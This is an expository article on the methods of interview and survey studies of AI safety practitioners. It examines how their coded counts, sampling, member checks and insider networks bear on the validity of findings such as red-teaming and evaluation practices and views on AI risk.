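# Interview and survey studies of AI safety practitioners and how their findings are validated

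## From interview answers to coded findings, and what there is to validate

AI safety practitioners are people whose job is to study, test, reduce or govern risks from AI systems, in a company, an institute, a university or a government. Researchers have mostly used interviews and surveys to learn how these people work, what gets in their way and what they expect from AI. They then sort the answers into categories and publish statements such as "most participants expected X". Validation means checking whether such statements are right. This first requires settling what the statements claim, which is less obvious than it seems.

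### Who the practitioners are, and why researchers ask them

Studies of AI safety practitioners differ in whom they include. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, requiring only that they identify themselves as working on research relevant to AI safety and ethics. This criterion was kept broad to include independent researchers, and governance staff who may never publish. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied people who do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave. It sought participants who had built or worked with public datasets of such attacks. Of the 22 who took part, fifteen were PhD students and one was still in high school. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field,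 Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 people about AI systems that do AI research. Participants needed a research post at one of the leading AI companies or published work on the subject, but not a job in safety. A sentence that begins "AI safety researchers believe" may therefore rest on quite different populations, so it is worth checking whom the study included.

Researchers interview AI safety practitioners, rather than relying on their papers, partly because much of the work leaves no public trace. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that they could not easily have observed red teaming because companies do it in confidential settings and academic teams usually keep theirs private until publication. Observation would also have told them little about the reasons behind a choice. Bo and colleagues add that a review of published papers covers only the research that somebody did,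 whereas they also wanted to know why researchers avoid certain methods. The sociologist Iddo Tavory argues more generally in *Interviews and Inference* (2020) that an interview is often the only way to learn about the options people did not take. In AI safety, one such option might be an evaluation that a team planned but never ran.

### From a recording to a count

Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may reorder them, skip some or follow up on an answer. Field and colleagues prepared 14 core questions in three blocks, with optional follow-up questions, and talked to each person for 40 to 60 minutes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and adapted the questions to them, partly to stop participants from describing an idealised version of their work.

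A survey asks everyone the same fixed questions, usually in writing, which makes the answers easy to compare across a larger group. But *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) points out that a written survey can only measure what the researcher already knows or expects to matter. Bo and colleagues used both a survey, which showed how disciplines differ, and interviews, which supplied reasons.

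The interviewer's freedom to follow the conversation makes the answers harder to count. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, five participants clearly preferred transparency rules to "red lines", meaning fixed limits that trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Several of the five brought this up without being asked directly. The other twenty did not necessarily prefer red lines. Silence on a topic in a semi-structured interview may only mean that the conversation went somewhere else, whereas a survey respondent who leaves a question blank has seen it and skipped it.

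After the interview, software or a typist transcribes the recording, and the researcher removes names and employers. The researcher then codes the transcript by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages to mark what they are about. The codebook lists the codes and the rules for when each applies. Some researchers derive the first codes from their research questions, others from reading the transcripts. Bo and colleagues started with the questions and revised the codes as they read. The researcher then groups several codes into a theme, a pattern of meaning that runs through them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reduced 47 sub-codes to 21 codes and then to three themes.

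Each step from interview answers to findings involves a judgement. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff who monitor company networks for intrusions, two coders first separated passages about writing scripts with a language model from passages about writing detection rules. They later decided that both were security engineering and merged them. I think a reader of network-security work would find this reasonable, but readers can no longer tell from a count for the merged theme how many people talked about scripts.

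An invented example shows how interview answers become a finding. A researcher interviews 20 evaluators, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. One of them says, "We'd planned three weeks for the autonomy tests, then the launch moved up and we stopped after eight days." The researcher gives this passage the code "test cut short before release". Under the rules in her codebook, this code applies when an evaluation ended early because of a release date, but not when the equipment failed. She has given other passages the codes "fewer test runs than planned" and "results arrived after the launch decision". She groups the three codes under the theme "release dates determine how deep testing goes". Finally, she counts the transcripts with at least one passage under that theme and writes, "9 of 20 evaluators said that release schedules limited their testing."

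That last sentence is a coded finding, a statement about participants that rests on codes or themes. It already differs slightly from the remark it was based on. Perhaps only four of the nine participants described a test that stopped early, and the other five were counted because their remarks were given neighbouring codes.

Real counts also depend on how a category is defined and who is included in the denominator. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. In the results section, they count only the 20 participants who clearly addressed deployment. Half of those expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. The two passages are worded differently, and the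 gap may be due to a looser category in the abstract.

Some methodologists would rather not use counts at all. Writing about health services in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) warn that a low count can obscure an important remark, but accept that counting can also expose a pattern that the researcher had overrated. Both points seem right for AI safety. If one of 20 evaluators in a hypothetical study had seen a manager suppress a test result, "1 of 20" would be accurate but would badly understate the interview's importance.

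### Five claims inside one finding

"9 of 20 evaluators said that release schedules limited their testing" reads like a single statement. A reader may take it to make any of these claims:

1. The nine evaluators said the words in the transcripts.
2. They meant what the researcher took them to mean.
3. The sample shares the pattern to the extent reported: nine people out of 20, talking about the same thing.
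4. Something similar holds for evaluators in general.
5. Teams really do test less when a release date is close.

Methodologists have long divided validity in similar ways. *Understanding and Validity in Qualitative Research* (Maxwell, 1992) distinguishes descriptive validity, interpretive validity, theoretical validity, generalizability and evaluative validity. The five claims above are more useful to a reader of an AI safety study because they go step by step from one person's words to a fact about companies. Each claim after the first can be false even when the one before it is true.

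A transcript can misstate what a participant said. If the software transcribes an evaluator's "we didn't finish" as "we did finish", everything based on that passage is wrong. This is the easiest error to catch, since the researcher can replay the recording or let the participant correct the text.

Even an accurate transcript can be ambiguous. An evaluator who says "We stopped after eight days" may be complaining that the new launch date cut testing short. They may also mean that the team had found the dangerous ability by day eight and saw no point in going on, and that the new date was a coincidence. The evaluator knows which is right, so the researcher can check by asking. Nevedal and colleagues recommend that interviewers ask clarifying questions during the interview. Researchers can instead ask afterwards through member checking, which means returning transcripts, quotations or findings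 to participants for correction or comment.

Even if the researcher understood every evaluator correctly, her count can be misleading. The nine may include one who lost two weeks of testing and another who lost an afternoon, or she may have overlooked two relevant passages in the last transcripts. Participants can't help much with these problems because none of them has read the other 19 interviews. A second coder can help by labelling the same passages independently. The two can then measure their intercoder agreement, which is how often they chose the same codes. It also helps to search for passages that contradict the theme and to report how many people were asked the question.

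Generalizing to all evaluators is a separate problem, because a count can be accurate for 20 interviewees who are unusual. Evaluators who resent their deadlines may be more willing to be interviewed, which would exaggerate how common the complaint is. Or those under the most pressure may have no time for an interview, which would make it look too rare. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, of whom three took part. Bo and colleagues suspect that the people who volunteered for their interviews were already engaged with research on human subjects, the topic of the study.

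Even if the researcher had drawn her 20 evaluators at random from a large population, a result of 9 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between about 26% and 66% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion). Checking this claim requires new respondents and information about the people who declined.

Nevedal and colleagues argue that reviewers should not count the lack of statistical generalizability as a limitation of interview studies, because these studies aim to understand particular people and settings in detail. I think this is a fair account of what interviews are for.

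But most readers of a policy brief that quotes "9 of 20 evaluators" will take the figure to describe evaluators in general, and that generalization needs separate evidence.

Finally, evaluators everywhere might say that deadlines cut their testing short, because people remember the painful cases, while dated test logs show that most tests ran to their planned end. The sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan, in *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), call inferring behaviour from what people say about it the "attitudinal fallacy". Tavory is less pessimistic, citing an estimate that what people say and what they do correlate at 0.52 on average, which he considers pretty high. That correlation leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained (0.52 squared is about 0.27). The estimate also comes from general research on attitudes and behaviour, and may not carry over to AI safety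 staff describing their own employer.

Tavory expects fairly dependable answers to questions about who, when and how, so "On what day did testing stop, and who decided?" is a safer question than "Do deadlines undermine safety?" Even so, claims about behaviour have to be checked outside the interview through triangulation, which means comparing a finding with evidence from another source or method.

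### Lincoln and Guba's criteria, and two views of a finding

Qualitative researchers often use a different vocabulary, based on four criteria that Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba introduced in 1985 and that Korstjens and Moser (2017) summarise in *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research*. Credibility is confidence that the findings are true and interpret the participants' views correctly. Transferability is the degree to which the results carry over to other settings, and the researcher must describe the setting in enough detail for readers to judge this. Dependability concerns the stability of the findings and the consistency of the analysis. Confirmability is the degree to which other researchers could confirm that the findings come from the data and not from the researcher's preferences. Credibility covers much of the first three claims about the evaluators and transferability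 bears on the fourth, but none of the criteria specifically addresses whether people do what they say.

According to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online textbook, many quantitative researchers see the new vocabulary as a relabelling of the old criteria. They also suspect that it rests on a subjectivist philosophy, and hold that research makes no sense without a reality that people can observe more or less accurately.

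Researchers across the field disagree about whether a finding can be right or wrong about the world. On the realist view, it can. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* applies this view by advising writers to identify whatever distorts a source's account and get as close as possible to a true one. On the other view, researcher and participant make the finding together, so an evaluator would tell a different story to a different interviewer, and two analysts would build different themes from the same story without either being mistaken.

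The two views lead to different judgements of the same procedure. Field and colleagues list as limitations that one author developed the codes alone and that they did not calculate agreement between coders. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, also had a single coder, who sorted 210 passages under 71 codes and then into six themes. It omitted an agreement score on principle, because it treated coding as interpretation and not as an exercise in reliability. It relied instead on the researcher's written reflections and a member check.

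Few people hold the second view in full. As Tavory notes, social researchers would have little reason to conduct interviews if an interview revealed nothing beyond itself. The two views can also apply to different parts of the same finding. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether "release dates decide how deep testing goes" is the best theme for the evaluators' remarks, but a second reader could apply the codebook's rules to the transcripts and find that seven evaluators made such remarks, not nine.

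## Interview studies of people who work on AI safety

Interview studies of AI safety practitioners are small, and their participants do different jobs. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some write policy about those tests, and some are AI researchers with views on safety. The most quotable numbers come from the AI researchers.

### AI researchers on automating their own work

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about AI systems that do AI research. They found seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could design better AI, which would in turn design even better AI. They found eight through workshops on related subjects at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, who were asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

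Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. But in 16, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 people (20 + 16 − 25) therefore ranked the risk among the worst while doubting explosive growth, so the "20 of 25" figure is not evidence that researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

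The abstract and the results also rank the concerns differently. According to the abstract, participants most often raised progress behind closed doors and the concentration of power, but in the results the concentration of power appears in only six transcripts, far fewer than the two concerns above. The abstract may reflect how much weight participants gave each concern rather than how many mentioned it, but the paper does not explain the difference.

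All seven participants at the leading AI companies described regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and most of them thought the path to automated research was fairly clear. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and some had hardly considered the subject. One said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants offered several explanations for the difference: company staff see the progress first-hand, believers leave universities for companies, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

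This divide is plausible, but it rests on only seven company participants and nine academics. All seven company participants are research scientists, while five of the nine academics are PhD students, so seniority may explain some of the difference. Recruitment route may also matter, but the participant table does not show how each person was recruited. There were also exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe. Field and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect the positions of whole institutions, because participants generally said their colleagues agreed with them. That evidence is second-hand, and people may overestimate how far their colleagues share their views.

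None of the 25 interviewees has a job description that mentions safety. The table lists research scientists, professors, students, a startup founder and a forecaster. Some of the research scientists may well work on safety teams, but the table doesn't show which. So a policy brief should not present "20 of 25" as the view of AI safety staff. The direction of the error is also unclear, because people who chose a career in reducing risk might worry more about automated research than other researchers do, or might rank some other danger above it. Safety staff at AI companies may know more than anyone in the sample about whether those companies will keep their best models to themselves, but may be less free to say what they know.

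Participants could adjust their answers or withdraw within 48 hours of the interview, and they could review their quotations before publication. This review protects against misquotation, and participants who read their quotations in context may notice that the researchers misunderstood them. But it does not check the counts, since participants cannot tell from their own quotations whether a count such as 20 is correct. The paper does not report how many people took up the offer. The study's only coder used an AI model to help sort participants' positions for the charts.

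### Why interview counts are lower bounds

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He looked for senior people, for a range of opinions and backgrounds, and for people he "could easily track down". Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential AI safety organisation, was available. McLean considers this a serious gap because many participants criticised the institute and he had little chance to hear its side.

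Of the 17 participants, seven thought the first human-level AI would broadly resemble the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean did not cover every topic in every interview, so he warns that "N respondents held view X" means that at least N held the view and thought it important enough to bring up, not that the rest disagreed.

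Simple arithmetic illustrates the warning. If *a* of *n* participants express a view and *d* reject it, the number who hold it lies between *a* and *n* − *d*. For takeover by a misaligned AI, the range is 7 to 15 of 17 participants, or 41% to 88%. McLean also reports that four participants thought a very fast transition to superhuman AI likely and one thought it unlikely. The number who thought it likely could be anywhere from 4 to 16, so these counts give almost no information about how common the view was, even within the sample.

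Field and colleagues put the number of participants who expected companies to keep advanced models internal at 17 in the abstract but ten in the results. Even if all five participants with no clear position expected this too, the total would be only 15, so the 17 must include at least two people whom the results place in another category.

A count is a lower bound only if the participants really expressed the view. One of McLean's charts shows how many major breakthroughs participants thought were still needed. He asked some of them directly and, by his own account, inferred the rest "from the vibe of the conversation". Such a count could be too high if an inference was wrong or a participant went along with a leading question. The bound also applies only to the sample, so "at least 7 of 17" does not mean at least 41% of the field.

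Comparing two counts from the same study is risky for similar reasons. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 11 participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automated research and five mentioned data. This doesn't establish that twice as many considered computing power a limit, because it may have come to mind more easily or the interviewer may have followed it up more often. The counts do show what people bring up, which is useful for studying what occupies them.

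Differences in wording make the problem worse. McLean's questions changed gradually over the course of the interviews, and participants often rejected his definition of human-level AI and answered a question they preferred. Even the term "AI safety" means different things to different people. Participants in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) interpreted it as the particular technical failures they dealt with at work. Interviewers can reduce the problem by ending every interview with a few identically worded questions and reporting how many people answered each one, while leaving the rest of the conversation open-ended.

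### Red teaming and responsible AI inside organisations

These interviews also cover subjects other than predictions about AI. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked 17 people involved in red teaming about their daily work, how they chose their attacks, how they got on with other departments and how they coped with harmful material. They recruited through social networks and then through participants' contacts. They used the first two interviews to improve the questions, and the remaining 15 averaged 46 minutes. All the participants worked in China, which the abstract does not mention, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

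The study describes three ways in which organisations weaken red teaming. Resistance occurs when a team finds a flaw that would be expensive to fix. Inertia sets in when red teamers know the developers' defences so well that they stop thinking of new attacks. In what the authors call "mediocracy", a company does just enough to stay out of trouble. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would avoid being the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least".

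The most striking account of resistance concerns weather prediction software. A red teamer said his team had got into the system and paused the sensors connected to the AI. Leaders at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for promotion on social media. Later they ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the blue team, the people defending the system, to win. The findings section describes "leadership" as furious, while the discussion section attributes the fury to clients. The red teamer worked for an outsourcing firm, so both could be correct, but a client rejecting bad news is different from an employer suppressing it. Emailing him the passage to check would probably have resolved the ambiguity.

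Ren and colleagues also report that red teaming often began only after the software was built (11 participants) and sometimes just before release (four). If these groups do not overlap, they cover all 15 people in the main round of interviews, including five university researchers who may know about companies' release schedules only second-hand. The figures may therefore be weaker evidence about company practice than they appear.

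Two coders independently read between five and ten transcripts in the first round of coding, discussed their differences and refined the codes until they agreed. The team's final set had 266 codes in 31 categories. Ren and colleagues do not report an agreement score, a check by participants or a section on limitations. The three dynamics usefully describe how red teaming can go wrong, but the study does not establish how often it goes wrong in these ways, especially outside China, where companies face different regulators. One participant's test began with a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion.

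In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (November 2026), Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied people even further from a typical AI safety team. Their 14 participants design, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking, in settings from police work to support for survivors. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to explain why people who sincerely hold ethical principles still build such different systems. They distinguish four moments: someone perceives a concern, judges how much it matters, acts on it if they can, and perhaps gets it built into the system.

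Two participants handled privacy differently, though both believed they were protecting people. One helped to build a chatbot for people who may be exploited, and assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect network addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. The other, who investigates trafficking online, would use any personal data that helped to find victims and regarded strict data protection as a hindrance.

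These findings may carry over to AI safety in one respect. An evaluator and a security engineer at the same company could both be committed to safety and still disagree about what it requires. An interviewer who only asks whether they take safety seriously would miss that disagreement. An outsider could look at the chatbot and see whether the button is there, but much of what practitioners say about their values can't be checked this way.

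Do-Ngoc and Carmel coded the interviews abductively, moving back and forth between the transcripts and existing theory, and looked closely at material that contradicted their emerging interpretation. They do not report a second coder or a member check, and some of their readings would have benefited from one. When they asked an investigator whether certain indicators could lead to racial profiling, the participant said, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the investigator's professional outlook made the concern hard to articulate, but the participant may also have been tired or considered the question legally delicate. Only the participant could explain the response, and even they might not know the reason for it.

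### Evaluators, company staff and government staff

Few studies concentrate on the people who evaluate advanced models. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on such evaluations for 30 minutes each. Most of those whose employers the paper identifies worked for outside evaluators. One worked at a "scaling lab", a company that trains very large models, and one worked in government. The interviewers adapted their questions to each role, and asked people who manage evaluations how easily they could mislead others when communicating the results, if they wanted to. This is a good question because it asks about opportunity rather than misconduct.

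Participants said that people judge evaluators mostly by their reputation and by impressions of their work. They also pointed out that AI companies are free to decide whether to give outsiders access to their models, and that the time a good evaluation needs conflicts with the pressure to release quickly. Staufer and colleagues list the participants behind each statement, and three people in the eight interviews analysed described the conflict with release schedules. That count is again a lower bound on how many held the view.

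As part of the same study, Staufer and colleagues read 20 published evaluation reports. Only seven specified the resources available to the evaluators, such as time, computing power and access to the model. This fits what the interviewees said, but it does not prove that evaluators lacked time, because most of the reports do not give enough information to tell.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, combined documents and interviews on a larger scale. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, on how much detail each gave about matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They then interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each. The abstract calls these "developer interviews", but two participants were from universities and one was from a civil society organisation. The other seven worked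 for companies or non-profits, and it is unclear whether all of them built models.

The scores show that developers reported less about environmental impacts after the third quarter of 2023, and the interviews were meant to explain why. One company participant said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This explanation is plausible, but it is one person's account of a motive, and the documents cannot confirm it. A company might also stop publishing figures that would help competitors.

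The design of these interviews makes independent confirmation harder. The interviewers showed participants the charts from the document analysis and then asked why the trends were occurring. This is a sensible way to collect explanations, but it assumes that the trends are real, and a participant who doubts them has to contradict the researchers. One author then selected quotations to put the numbers in context. Agreement between the quotations and the charts is therefore unsurprising and does not count as a second piece of evidence.

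For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026 about which details an evaluation report should contain. The number of interviews is 12 in the body of the paper but ten in the abstract. The paper also reports high agreement between two coders who extracted recommendations from 52 published papers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 to 0.90 on several categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). These kappa values do not apply to the interviews.

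Government staff appear in these studies mostly as individual participants in mixed samples. None of the studies set out to interview the staff of a government AI institute as a group, so there is very little interview evidence for claims about how such institutes work.

### A small field that interviews itself

The people who study AI safety practitioners often belong to the same circle as the practitioners. McLean quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, at length as a participant, and two years later Krueger co-authored the study by Field and colleagues. Anka Reuel is an author of all three evaluation studies above. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains people for AI safety research, funded both Field and colleagues and Staufer and colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography (a study based on observing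 a community) by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. If two of these studies reach the same conclusion, their participants may overlap, and anonymity prevents readers from checking.

Removing names is not enough to keep participants anonymous in a field this small. "A biosecurity evaluator at a government institute" might describe only three people in a whole country, and their colleagues would recognise which of them was speaking from the way they talk. For this reason, Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify participants by letters and keep the details of organisations and projects vague. Staufer and colleagues let each participant decide how much to reveal, and three of the ten did not want their type of organisation listed.

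Other studies have protected participants' identities less carefully. Ren and colleagues publish each participant's age, gender, role, team size and area of work. Only two of the 17 are women, so a colleague could recognise them with little other information, and the paper quotes participants criticising their own employers. Field and colleagues use general descriptions in their participant table, but their appendix includes the name of the university alongside quotations from a participant listed in the table only as a PhD student.

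Protecting participants makes a study harder to check. A reader who doesn't know whether a complaint about deadlines came from a company or an outside evaluator can't judge where else it might apply. Field and colleagues promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts at the end of the research. This is reassuring for a participant who works at a secretive company, but nobody will be able to recode the interviews to check the count of 20.

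Confidentiality agreements restrict what participants can say. The interviewers in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), a study of people who test language models for harms such as stereotyping, asked participants to describe their experiences "without discussing confidential information". Reuel and colleagues (2025) invited participants to say when they were not permitted to answer. These instructions are necessary, but the resulting gaps are not random, because a dangerous result in an unreleased model is the kind of information an agreement is likely to cover. An evaluator who has seen such a result may talk about something else, and the transcript will look the same as one from an evaluator who has seen nothing. Interviewers could record "not permitted to answer" separately from "did not come up", which would at least show where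 the gaps are.

An employer may also want to approve what its staff say in public. Field and colleagues told participants that they were speaking for themselves and not necessarily for any organisation, but an employer does not have to accept that distinction. Staufer and colleagues promised not to share anything until the interviewee had seen it and confirmed it in writing. They later excluded two of their ten interviews, both off the record, because they could not confirm the attributions in time. They do not say whether the interviewees or their employers caused the delay.

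Having participants approve their quotations makes the remaining ones more likely to be accurate. It may also make the sample blander, since people are more likely to withhold a damaging remark than a dull one. The two excluded interviews might have been the frankest of the ten, or they might have added nothing new. Readers could judge how much is missing if a study reported how many passages participants withdrew and roughly what they were about. The descriptions would have to be very general to avoid revealing what participants had withdrawn.

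Recruitment through acquaintances is common, partly because an evaluator who can't discuss much of her work is more likely to talk to a friend of a colleague than to a stranger. Eleven of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's 14 participants came through professional connections or referrals, as did all ten in the 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues. But friends tend to have read the same essays and discussed them with each other, so agreement among ten people from one network is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. Field and colleagues' request for people who might disagree is an easy partial remedy, although the network already knows any sceptics it recommends.

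Interviewers from the community understand the jargon, know which follow-up questions to ask and can recognize evasive answers. But they are less likely to ask participants to explain what everyone in the field takes for granted. Participants may also expect to meet the interviewer again as a colleague, a reviewer or a job applicant, which gives them a reason to be polite. Some studies disclose the interviewers' connection to the field. Bo and colleagues, for example, include a statement about their own involvement in AI safety and ethics, and had two further authors code interviews independently. Another option would be to pair an insider with an interviewer from outside the field, though the outsider would need time to learn the vocabulary.

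The table below lists the checks that six of the studies reported for their interviews. A blank means the study reported no check of that kind.

| Study | Interviews | Second coder | Check by participants | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 25 | | Could review quotations and adjust answers | |
| McLean | 17 | | Many commented on early drafts | |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | Two coders for 5–10 transcripts; no agreement score | | |
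| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | 14 | | | Examined contradictory material |
| Staufer and colleagues | 10, of which 8 analysed | | Written confirmation before sharing | 20 evaluation reports |
| Reuel and colleagues (2025) | 10 | | | 186 developer reports and 248 later sources |

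## Surveys of AI safety researchers and staff

Survey answers are easier to count than interview remarks because every respondent sees the same questions. But there is no complete list of AI safety practitioners to sample at random. Researchers have instead recruited respondents at a conference, at a private gathering, on online forums and from the author lists of machine learning papers, or hand-picked a panel. Some of the most quotable results depend as much on how respondents were recruited as on what the field thinks.

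### A conference sample

Bo and colleagues wanted to know how researchers in AI safety and ethics regard research on people, such as interviews, fieldwork and experiments with users, and what stops them from doing more of it. They recruited unpaid participants, mainly by contacting attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI) who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. They found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers.

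Of the 93 respondents, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (psychology, human-computer interaction and similar subjects), 25 as governance and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethics). Bo and colleagues included two attention checks, questions that catch people who click through without reading, and discarded only responses that failed both. This rule is lenient, but unpaid experts have little reason to click through a survey they don't care about.

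The sample represents academics interested in safe and ethical AI reasonably well, but staff at AI companies poorly. Only seven respondents worked in industry and two in government, compared with 66 in universities, and a third of the sample had no more than two years' experience. The paper doesn't report how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

Bo and colleagues' main finding is that technical researchers value research involving people less than sociotechnical researchers do. They described four risks (programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased AI decisions and human extinction) and asked respondents to rate the usefulness of four methods for each. Some methods involved people, and the others were purely computational or theoretical. For a serious, current risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points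 higher than the others. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, 0.38 weaker for less serious risks and 0.33 weaker for future ones.

Added together, these effects show that technical researchers are less keen on research involving people than their sociotechnical colleagues are but don't reject it, which is a milder picture than the paper's talk of undervaluing. They preferred methods involving people by about 0.42 points for a serious, current risk and were nearly indifferent (0.09) for extinction, a serious but future risk. They leaned toward other methods only for less serious future risks (−0.29).

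Respondents in every discipline also scored higher on wanting to study people than on actually doing so, and Bo and colleagues conclude that the field does too little of this research. This result is shaky because it subtracts answers given on different scales. The practice question ran from "never" to "always", and the aspiration question from "definitely not" to "definitely". A researcher who would definitely run experiments where they fit, and does so in half of her projects, gets a gap of two points without neglecting anything. Respondents could also say they wanted to do this research without giving up anything else, and they might have wished for more benchmarks too if asked in the same way.

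The 17 interviewees were volunteers from the survey, and ten had done research on people or something close to it. Only one worked in industry. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews may lack the strongest sceptics, because the volunteers were probably interested in the topic. They also argue that disciplines differ more than they measured, because people hostile to the topic were less likely to take part. This follows only if the missing sceptics are mainly technical researchers. If sceptics in every discipline ignored the invitation, all the scores are too high and the differences between them may be about right.

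Survey respondents rated harm to their careers as a minor obstacle to research on people, at an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, but a low average can hide a few people for whom the obstacle is decisive. One technical interviewee avoided such studies because she wanted recognition as a theorist and feared that colleagues would attribute her choice of topic to her being a woman.

### An invited gathering

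The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033.

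The surprising answers were about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favored spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which has long been a central concern of the field. This preference came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032.

One critic objected to how these answers came about. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and their reading list included memos by prominent members of that circle arguing for work on human takeovers. The critic argued that polling these readers and then announcing that the field's leaders agree mostly amplifies views that were already prominent. The critic guessed that the invited circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

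An organiser conceded that the event selects for concern about existential risk, that talks and popular memos stressed human takeovers, and that some attendees answered after reading the memos. But the organiser said that they had soon begun to rank the memos by attendees' votes, and that many attendees would have thought about these questions long before. The organiser also thought it likely that many had answered before opening the memos, but did not have the full data. Survey software usually records when each response arrives, so the organisers could compare early answers with late ones to get some idea of whether the reading changed minds, although this could not correct for who was invited.

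Other commenters focused on the guest list. One named five groups with their own views of AI risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. The same commenter doubted that "leaders" was the right word for such a mixed gathering. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups had decent representation. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what one well-connected circle believed in early 2026, but it can't establish that AI safety practitioners in general want to move resources away from work on misaligned AI.

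In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported that he had sent the survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues and received 44 responses. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that the risk estimates were higher than in similar surveys. One possible reason, which Bensinger had raised, was that respondents knew he considered the risk high and adjusted their answers towards his view.

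### A chosen panel beside an open poll

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements about AI alignment in private. It then opened the same statements, plus one more, to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Both groups used a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The open poll received 1,444 votes across its 15 statements, or about 96 per statement.

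The panel and the forum readers differed most on s-risks, which are possible futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2), and the readers towards disagreeing (−1.2), that work on s-risks matters more at the margin than work on existential risk. This gap may reflect who was on the panel rather than a difference in expertise. Howie Lempel, a commenter, went through the names and found that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, another on astronomical suffering, and at least one more had a strong focus on suffering. Lempel argued that nobody would say close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on these subjects.

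CaML replied that the criticism was fair, but that people who had thought deeply about the subject were still useful for anchoring the poll. It said the caveat could move from the end of the report to the top. That would help readers, but it wouldn't make the comparison informative, because if an organisation chooses a panel with many specialists in suffering, the panel will probably consider suffering important.

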